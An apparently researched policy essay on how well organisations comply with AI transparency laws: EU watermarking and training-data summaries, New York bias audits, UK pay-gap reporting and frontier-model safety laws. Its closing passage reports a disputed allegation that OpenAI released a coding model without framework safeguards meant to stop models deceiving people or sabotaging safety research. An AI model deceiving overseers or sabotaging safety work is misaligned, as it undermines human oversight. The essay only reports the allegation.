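Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty began. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for three kinds of machine-readable mark:

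- a note in the file's metadata (the hidden text stored with an image) that AI made it;
- an invisible watermark, which slightly alters the pixels in a pattern that software can recognise; and
- a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the image that software can match against a database.

One study found a mark in 19 of 50 generative AI systems (38%). Systems run by the model's developer were the most likely to have one.

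| Kind of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Of these, marked only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the developer of the model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Built on another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Another developer's model under the company's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 5 |

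The AI Act places the marking duty on whoever provides the finished system, so an app maker cannot assume that the model's developer has fulfilled it. Several apps used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose open-source software includes a watermark, but the researchers could not detect the watermark in many of these apps. Small app makers may also be hard to pursue, because only three of the 40 systems that were not on Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country.

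Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always put one on the image, and another five let users remove it or added it only in the free version. The legal duty covers only deepfakes, and the researchers did not judge whether their pictures of Trump legally counted as deepfakes.

The 38% could understate readiness for the law because the researchers could detect only watermarks that had a public detector. They would have missed any others that providers did not mention in their documentation. They also tested only two images per system. If a system marked half its images at random, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither test image had a mark. The figure could also overstate readiness, because the researchers counted a system as marked if its provider said so in its documentation. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, which anyone can delete and social media sites often strip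 automatically. Only eight used an invisible watermark.

It is legally unclear whether metadata alone is enough. Providers must make their marks effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act's recitals suggest several techniques, but *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that they set no formats or measurement criteria. A tester can therefore show that an image has no detectable mark, but has no official standard for deciding whether a weak mark breaks the law.

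Rijsbosch and colleagues did not present their figures as a compliance rate, since the duty did not yet apply. All 50 systems were on the market before August 2026, so they had a grace period until 2 December. Repeating the test before then could not have found a violation unless a provider had replaced its system. Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of the grace period that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so a before-and-after comparison would now take little work.

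Such a comparison would need a wide search for watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) names only Google, Meta and Amazon as companies that, to its authors' knowledge, had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found one in Stability AI's own product.

### Why marks in text are harder to test

Providers can mark generated text by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, since text has no pixels to alter and loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two lists at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. If each list contains half the words, about 100 words in a 200-word unmarked text would come from the favoured list. If a detector counts 130, the text is almost certainly marked, because fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would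 reach that number by chance.

Nobody can do the count without the key. A researcher who sees no pattern in a chatbot's answers cannot tell whether the provider left out the watermark or used one that only its own detector can read. This is a mild form of null compliance, because the researcher knows that the duty applies but not whether the provider has met it.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations have signed a voluntary EU code on marking AI content and have promised to provide detectors. It argues that outsiders still cannot independently check companies' claims about marking text, and warns that marking could become a formality. Google introduced a text watermark in 2024, while OpenAI built one but did not release it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its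 Claude models.

*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that when the grace period ended, companies were still struggling to let the public check whether text was AI-generated. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors.

A public detector would also have to be accurate. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes one limit on how often a detector attributes a text to a provider whose watermark the text lacks, and another on how often it misses a text that contains the watermark. A provider could avoid almost all false attributions by setting a very strict threshold, but its detector would then miss many marked texts, especially edited ones. A regulator that checked only one error rate could therefore approve a useless detector.

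### Counting training-data summaries

A training-data summary is easier to check because the provider must publish it. The AI Office released a six-page template in July 2025, in which providers describe the public and private datasets they used, the websites they collected data from, any use of customers' or AI-generated data, and the steps they took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary must cover every stage of training and appear on the provider's website and wherever the provider distributes the model.

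OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models still had no meaningful summary of their training data. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of this data.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched more widely, using search engines and checking model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They found four summaries, all from smaller or non-commercial developers or from Hugging Face itself, plus a Microsoft file that resembled the template but lacked its title. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers are unlikely to have overlooked summaries from Google and OpenAI, because both companies had told the news site Euractiv that they were working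 on understanding the requirements. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries.

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab reports its results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and on a live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

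| Count | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4, plus the Microsoft file | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later tracker | 80 | 46 |

Most large developers started publishing summaries between March and August, just before the AI Office could impose fines. The deadline is a likely reason, though press criticism and a better search may also explain part of the increase. Chinese developers published later. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax, but the tracker also lists summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

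The doubling after August does not mean that compliance improved. If each summary covered one model, 66% of models (39 of 59) had a summary in August and 63% (80 of 126) had one on the later tracker. These figures are not compliance rates, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. The 80 summaries also include some for models that do not need one until August 2027, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023.

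Some of the missing summaries may also be lawfully absent. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that one document might cover both if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is without knowing how OpenAI built the two models.

#### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues grade a summary by checking 242 items. Each item scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, and important items count for more. They then average the scores into one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. In January, the Swiss model Apertus scored 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33%. The Phi-4 file's answer to a question about public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal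 information".

Of the 64 summaries graded on the later tracker, 15 received an A or B for transparency, 46 some form of C, and three some form of D. None of the summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI scored above a C+.

A grade of C does not prove a violation. The researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers that disclosed more. One person scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the result, so there were no independent scores to compare. A high grade can also be easier to earn for some models than for others. For example, Bria AI said it trained only on licensed data, and the template asks for relatively little information about such data.

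The lab's August post describes more specific omissions. The template calls for the web domains a provider collected data from, but no provider named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so a reader could not look up which pages it contained. Some providers wrote that they "may use" a safeguard, which does not show whether they did.

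These gaps also weaken enforcement. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content of summaries but can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of scientific experts. A newspaper that cannot tell whether a developer copied its articles has little basis for a complaint, much like a job applicant in New York who does not know that software scored the application.

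Rather than rely on complaints alone, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler describes these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so it has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also an interest in persuading companies that they need help.

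#### California

Researchers have examined some of the disclosures under AB 2013 but have not produced a comparable count. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Google's statements as brief and vague. Google used a single statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, YouTube and Gemini. The paper concludes that none of the disclosures it reviewed was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models. This conclusion is about how useful the disclosures are, and a short statement could still satisfy the law.

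### Model pages on Hugging Face

Most developers who share models on Hugging Face are far less prominent than OpenAI or Google. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for any sign that these developers were responding to the AI Act. They collected every public page they could retrieve for models, datasets and small applications created by 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million "cards", the descriptions developers write for these pages, for the Act's name, abbreviation or official number.

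The search produced 2,000 matches. Two researchers labelled each one independently and agreed on about 95% of them before discussing the rest. They discarded cards that were not in English or did not concern the Act, including some about Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia". This left 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000: 1,012 for models, 211 for datasets and 171 for applications.

Of those, 1,128 (81%) contained only a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some developers declared that they complied, and others said compliance was up to users. Few explained how anyone had met the requirements. Most of the remaining cards described tools for checking compliance or used the text of the Act as data.

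The one-in-3,000 figure is an even poorer measure of compliance than New York's 5% posting rate. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a developer may comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a training-data summary under another title. Many models on the site are not general-purpose models, and many of those that are fall under the open-source exemption, which removes the duty to write technical documentation. A developer may also declare compliance on a model's card without having complied.

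Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One developer argued that a model fell outside the Act because its training had used fewer than 10²³ computing operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act. A model below it can still be subject to duties that depend on how people use it.

Users could report violations on the site's discussion pages, but few do. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, out of more than a million. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three.

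Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite studies that avoid the problem of searching for the Act's name by checking what the documentation contains. In one, only 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described where the data came from. But the researcher compared the cards with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed to 2027 and 2028, so these gaps are not yet violations either.

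### Where self-assessment tools stop

A small developer unsure about the law may turn to a free online compliance checker. The user describes an AI system, usually through a questionnaire, and the tool lists the rules that seem to apply. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12 that were public, popular and based on the final text of the Act. They checked which of 18 articles each tool covered.

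| Part of the AI Act | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses (Article 5) and high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Chatbot notices, marking and deepfake labels (Article 50) | 9 |
| Duties on general-purpose models (Article 53) | 7 |
| Risk management, data quality, human oversight and similar duties (Articles 9–15) | 4 or 5 each |
| Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 |
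| Registration in the EU's database (Article 49) | 3 |

The tools cover the classification of systems better than the duties that follow from it. A user can report in a short questionnaire whether software ranks job applicants, but a tool would need evidence, such as test results or records, to check whether the provider has tested the software properly. Some makers may have left out these duties on purpose because they wanted only to classify systems, but a user could still mistake the result for a complete list of duties.

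Only two of the 12 tools covered both registration and the fundamental-rights assessment, which some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out before use. One of them, a customised version of ChatGPT, gave answers that depended on the wording of the question, and it gave opposite answers about the same system when the researchers changed the underlying model. The European Commission's checker covered registration but not the assessment. Tao and colleagues selected and inspected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved since, and the postponement of the high-risk rules gives their makers more time to improve them.

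The researchers did not see any of the 12 tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A user who misunderstands a term gets the wrong result, and a user who wants a lighter classification can change the description and try again. The tools share a weakness with the threshold assessment for a DPIA, since nobody outside the organisation reviews the answers to either.

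## Which features of the laws went with non-compliance

Most of these laws let an organisation decide whether a duty applies, based on its own description of the system. Local Law 144 allows this discretion and has other features that make violations hard to detect, and researchers found few published audits. Organisations produced documents more often when outsiders could tell that one was due, but many of those documents were vague or incomplete.

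### Comparing the laws

The table compares five duties. A duty's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, such as an employer's use of a covered tool. No reliable DPIA figure exists for companies, so the table uses a result from EU institutions, which follow a parallel law.

| Feature | Bias audit (Local Law 144) | DPIA (GDPR) | Explanation on request (GDPR) | US federal AI inventory | Training-data summary (AI Act) |
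|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The organisation | The company, which says whether software made the decision | Each agency | The provider, though the answer is often obvious |
| Can outsiders see the trigger? | No | Rarely | They see the request, but not how the company decided | Partly, through contracts | Usually, because the model is on the market |
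| Central filing | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does the duty-holder have the data? | Often not, because the vendor holds it | Usually | Usually, unless another company produced the score | Yes, but spread across many offices | Yes |
| How the enforcer finds problems | Mostly complaints | Complaints and some investigations of its own | Mostly complaints | Reviews by official auditors | Requests for information, complaints and expert alerts |
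| Could disclosure create liability under another law? | Yes, discrimination law | Rarely, because few organisations publish | Sometimes, as in disputes over pay | Rarely | Yes, copyright law |
| Main result | Audits found for 5% of 391 employers | 47% of 79 DPIAs fell short on risks to people | 24 of 26 home insurers replied, none with a complete explanation | 5 of 20 inventories complete | 4 summaries found in January 2026 and 39 in August |

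Organisations usually produced some reply or document when an outsider knew to expect one. Nearly all the insurers replied to customers who wrote to them, and those customers knew that a reply was due. Most large AI developers, which could not plausibly deny having released their well-known models, had published a training-data summary by August 2026.

The content was much weaker, and outsiders could rarely check it.

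Central filing helps with some of these problems. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their bias audits to DCWP, the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. Employers could then no longer silently replace old results, and DCWP could see at once which audits had expired. Central filing would not reveal an employer that had never filed. US agencies file their inventories centrally, but they still choose which systems to list.

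Local Law 144 has an unfavourable entry in every row, but it did not necessarily have the lowest compliance. Letting employers decide whether the law applies to them might encourage violations, but it also prevents researchers from counting them.

### When publishing an audit pays

A simple calculation shows how these features could affect an employer that uses a covered tool and cares only about money. Publishing an audit pays only if:

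*audit cost + expected liability from publishing < chance of being caught × fine*

The expected liability is the extra chance of a lawsuit multiplied by what the lawsuit would cost. For the fine, the example uses the theoretical maximum of $547,500, which is $1,500 a day for a year. The other figures are hypothetical:

- an audit costs $20,000;
- publishing it adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $400,000, for an expected liability of $20,000; and
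- an employer that publishes nothing has a 2% chance of being caught during the year.

Publishing would cost this employer $40,000. Hiding would cost 0.02 × $547,500 = $10,950 on average, so the employer would save about $29,000 by breaking the law. Publishing is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds $40,000 ÷ $547,500, or about 7.3%.

The next table changes one or two figures at a time.

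| Change to the example | Cost of publishing | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $10,950 | Hide |
| Vendors must supply data, which halves the audit cost | $30,000 | $10,950 | Hide |
| A new law removes the extra liability | $20,000 | $10,950 | Hide |
| Both of these changes | $10,000 | $10,950 | Publish |
| The chance of being caught rises to 10% | $40,000 | $54,750 | Publish |
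| The chance rises to 10%, but DCWP penalises only 30 days | $40,000 | $4,500 | Hide |

Most of the features in the comparison affect the chance of being caught. To catch an employer that has broken the law, DCWP must question it and then show that the law covers its tool. Suppose DCWP questions 20% of employers each year. If it can prove coverage in half of these cases, the chance of being caught is 10% a year. If employers can usually argue that the software was only one factor, and DCWP proves coverage in one case out of ten, the chance is 2%. A clearer definition could therefore raise the chance fivefold without DCWP questioning more employers.

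The true chance of enforcement is unknown, because DCWP's review of 32 companies covered only those that had published audits. There is no public record of a fine, which suggests that the chance was very low in the law's first years, though WilmerHale reports that DCWP now has more capacity for data-driven investigations.

The maximum fine is also uncertain. The statute, as published by the City of New York, caps the first violation at $500, so an employer with no earlier violations would owe at most $546,500 over 365 days. If each missing notice counted as a later violation, failing to notify 100 applicants could add $150,000. The city can also ask a court to order compliance, and an employer that is caught would then have to publish as well as pay the fine. In the example, that would raise the average cost of hiding only slightly, from $10,950 to $11,750.

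The calculation leaves out employers that comply simply because it is the law or because they want to reassure applicants. It also includes only two options, publishing and hiding. An employer could instead stop using the tool, or give its score so little weight that the law no longer applies. Changing the weight might cost almost nothing, so a higher fine could lead some employers to rewrite their hiring procedures instead of publishing an audit.

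### How discrimination law discourages publication

Local Law 144 gives employers no protection from lawsuits based on the audits they publish. It expressly preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might therefore advise an employer that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing an audit that could be used as evidence in a discrimination case.

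The incentive to hide a result is strongest after the employer has paid for the audit. The $20,000 is already spent, so the employer compares only the expected liability from publishing with the expected fine for not publishing. With a 2% chance of being caught, publishing costs less on average if it raises the chance of the $400,000 lawsuit by less than about 2.7 percentage points. An employer with high impact ratios might expect a smaller increase and publish, while one with low ratios might expect a larger increase and keep the audit private. An employer that suspects a bad result can also avoid creating the evidence by not commissioning an audit.

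Some evidence fits this explanation. Auditors described clients who had paid for audits and kept them private. Several also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, but Wright and colleagues found that only 2.3% of published ratios did. One employer removed its report before the researchers' search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer the researchers, and may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

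Fear of lawsuits does not stop everyone from publishing audits with low ratios, however, since 53% of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

The size of the liability is also uncertain. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled the first federal case about discrimination by hiring software for $365,000. That is less than the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144, but far more than DCWP is likely to collect. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, which a New York bias audit would have missed because it does not cover age. Federal agencies have since moved away from the rules behind the four-fifths threshold. This may reduce the risk of a federal case, but people can still sue privately.

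A legislature could remove much of this disincentive by barring courts from using a published audit as evidence. But applicants who had suffered discrimination would lose evidence the law made available to them. Employers could instead file the full audit confidentially with the regulator, which would help enforcement but give job seekers little information.

### Why "predicted" is too strong a word

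The table covers too few duties to show that these features predicted which laws organisations would ignore. It has only five, while six features with two possible values each can combine in 64 ways. Several features also occur together. Local Law 144 has a hidden trigger, no central filing, data held by vendors and an enforcer that waited for complaints, so we cannot tell from its results which of these mattered most.

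Legislatures did not choose these features at random. Companies lobby hardest against rules that would cost them the most, and a legislature may respond by giving them more discretion. Their opposition could then explain both the discretion and the low compliance. In New York, software vendors and hiring platforms asked for a narrower definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), and some of them might also have resisted complying with a stricter law.

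The results in the table also measure different things. The New York figure counts documents among all the employers checked, whether or not the law covered them. The DPIA figure measures quality, and the federal figure measures whether a form was complete. Ranking the five duties by these percentages would therefore be meaningless. Choosing the features after seeing the results is another problem, because almost any set of failures will have something in common.

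Changes in compliance under a single law are more informative than differences between laws, because many of the law's features stay the same. Training-data summaries increased just before the AI Office could impose fines, although the duty to publish them had not changed. This suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered, but it may not have been the only cause. An experiment can separate its effect from that of other causes more reliably.

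### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally hired its own auditor, as companies do under Local Law 144.

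The old system required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

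The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
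4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these factories, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each system, so it is unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest auditors.

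The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. This is a modest change, which would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if readings followed a bell curve. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions.

This experiment gives much stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of AI laws, because random assignment made the two groups alike on average. But the four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately, but that evidence did not come from the random assignment.

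The new system did not lead more factories to submit audits. In the first year, 70% of factories under the new system submitted one, compared with 74% under the old system. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. About 30% of factories did not submit an audit, even though they risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Some had closed or changed their products, and factories that did not submit an audit usually claimed that the rule did not cover them.

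The experiment therefore supports changing how Local Law 144 auditors are chosen and paid if the aim is more accurate audits, but it gives no reason to expect that this change would make more employers publish their audits. Re-checking a bias audit would also be harder than re-measuring a chimney, because a second team would need the vendor's records and would have to check which applicants the first auditor had left out.

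The fall in pollution may also have no equivalent under Local Law 144. Gujarat's regulator penalised factories often and reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, so an accurate report could have serious consequences. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so more accurate audits would put pressure on an employer only if applicants, customers or courts responded to them.

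### Gender pay gap reporting in Britain

Britain's gender pay gap rules have a much clearer trigger than Local Law 144. An employer must report if it had at least 250 employees on a fixed date, 5 April for private companies (Lewis Silkin, *Gender pay gap reporting*, 2026). It then has a year to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. Employers must post the figures on their own website and on a central government portal, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the rules.

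Most UK employers report their gender pay gaps on time. HRreview's *Gender pay gap 'largely unchanged' as most UK employers report disparities* counts 10,650 reports by the 2025 deadline from around 11,000 employers that had to file, or about 97%. It also puts the share of late reports at about 5%, so the true on-time rate may be slightly lower. That share was 14% in 2020–21.

EHRC's *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25* (2025) announced that the regulator had reached 100% reporting. It said that ten organisations had missed the deadline, but that all had since reported or shown that the rules did not cover them. The ten cannot include every late employer, because Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026) found through a freedom of information request that the regulator had sent 625 warning notices for 2025. The ten were probably those that still had not reported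 by September, when the regulator drew attention to them.

The New York searches took place a few months after enforcement began, so a law's first year is a fairer comparison. MoneyAge's *Over three-quarters of UK companies pay men more on average than women* reports that about 1,500 companies missed the first British deadline, in 2018. It gives a total of 10,000 companies, but does not make clear whether this includes the late ones. The on-time rate was about 85% if it does and about 87% if it does not.

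The British figures are shares of employers that had to report, unlike New York's 5% posting rate, so the gap between them does not measure a difference in compliance. The British case does show that a clear threshold makes it possible to calculate a true compliance rate. The regulator can also tell most late employers from exempt ones and send each late employer a warning.

Fines cannot explain the high compliance rate. The regulator sent 1,886 warning notices for the 2023 to 2025 deadlines, but the law firm Lewis Silkin found no investigations, court orders or fines, and it questions whether the regulator has the legal power to enforce the reporting rules. Under the New York calculation, an expected fine of zero would lead every employer to hide its results. British employers may have feared an unlimited court fine or disliked being named in public. Either way, being easy to identify seems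 to have mattered more than actual fines.

Reporting is also easier in Britain because employers already have the payroll data and do not need an outside auditor or a vendor's help. An unfavourable result does not make an employer stand out, because about 78% of those that reported on time in 2025 had a gap in favour of men. A gap in average pay is not unlawful in itself, although Lewis Silkin warns that employees could use inaccurate figures in a claim. Britain's rules differ from New York's in all these ways, so the size threshold and central portal cannot fully explain Britain's higher compliance.

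High reporting rates are also weak evidence that the reports are accurate or that pay gaps are narrowing. The regulator wrote to 42 employers, roughly 0.4% of those covered, about the accuracy of their 2025 figures. Lewis Silkin understands that it looks for problems such as medians that are impossible given an employer's other figures, which is much easier when all the reports are in one place. Although reporting was nearly complete, the national median pay gap fell only from 8.95% to 8.6% in a year.

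### The case for letting employers decide

Discretion over scope can spare employers an audit that would achieve little. Two companies may use the same software, one to reject applicants automatically and the other to sort CVs that a recruiter will read anyway. A test based on how much the software's score affects the decision can treat them differently. A size threshold is easier to check but can miss the riskier employer. Under a rule like Britain's, a company with 249 employees would be exempt even if its software rejected thousands of applicants.

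Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove much of employers' discretion but require more audits. Suppose 1,000 employers use scoring software and the score carries the most weight at 200 of them. The present rule would require 200 audits, and the broader rule 1,000. At $20,000 each, the extra 800 would cost $16 million a year, or less if employers could share audits. Some of the extra audits would cover tools that hardly affect anyone, but others would reveal real problems, because a score that counts for a third of the decision can still determine who gets an interview.

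Discretion may also encourage employers to rely less on software. *Null Compliance* notes that a firm can leave the law's scope by giving a score less weight, which may be what some supporters of the law wanted. Hiring with less software is not necessarily fairer. Michael Schulman, the employment lawyer who spoke to Columbia News Service, said some clients worried about returning to traditional recruitment. In private equity and investment banking, this often means alumni associations and word of mouth, which may not reach a diverse group of applicants. These are employers' own accounts, passed on by their lawyer, and nobody has measured the effect.

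Low use of covered tools could explain much of the low posting rate. Students found audits for 5.2% of employers with open jobs in New York City. With an 80% chance of finding each posted audit, they would have got the same result if only 6.6% of those employers were in scope and all of them complied. In that case, discretion would have caused no non-compliance. The widespread use of applicant tracking software makes it doubtful, but not impossible, that so few employers were in scope.

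The city could require large employers to declare each year whether software scores their applicants and how much weight the scores carry. A declaration would cost far less than an audit, and employers could still argue that their tools were out of scope. Some declarations would be inaccurate, so DCWP would have to check a sample by interviewing recruiters and examining past decisions.

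## What the findings imply for frontier model obligations

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and most of them are well known. Regulators can therefore list the developers that a law covers, which New York's DCWP cannot do for employers that use hiring software. With such a list, it is much easier to tell whether a missing document is a violation. Other weaknesses of the early laws remain, because developers still judge their own risks and outsiders cannot see models that a company uses only internally.

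### What the law now requires

Three laws place duties specifically on frontier developers, the companies that train these models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
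| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for most duties | As in California |
| Published | Summaries of safety documents, in some cases | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Filed with the authorities | Incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
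| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under Article 55, a provider must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are those that come from a model's advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. A provider whose model reaches the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides, whereas a New York employer decides privately whether the city's law covers its hiring software.

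The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework explaining how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in the EU. Independent evaluators must normally test the model, unless it resembles one already known to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company has to publish summaries only where this would help to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in another way.

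SB 53 relies more on publication. California's governor signed it on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers above the revenue threshold, which MultiState (2025) puts at $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

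They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, according to CalMatters. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

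Legislators weakened SB 53 shortly before they passed it. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and exempted good-faith statements. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

New York's bill kept its higher fines for longer than California's did, according to a San Francisco Public Press comparison. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and legislators agreed on amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gives developers less time to report an incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

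The federal government relies on a nominally voluntary arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. One of them was Mythos 5, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so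 outsiders cannot check what developers have to do or whether they do it.

### Evidence of compliance so far

No known study has calculated a compliance rate for SB 53, although its most basic duty, publishing a framework, would be easy to check. A researcher could list the developers above both thresholds, look for a framework on each one's website and compare its contents with what the law requires. Official figures will be less informative. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year from 1 January 2027, but only in anonymous and combined form.

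The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 without following its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards for some models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

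OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, Fortune reports. On this reading, a model that could not work independently for long periods did not need the safeguards.

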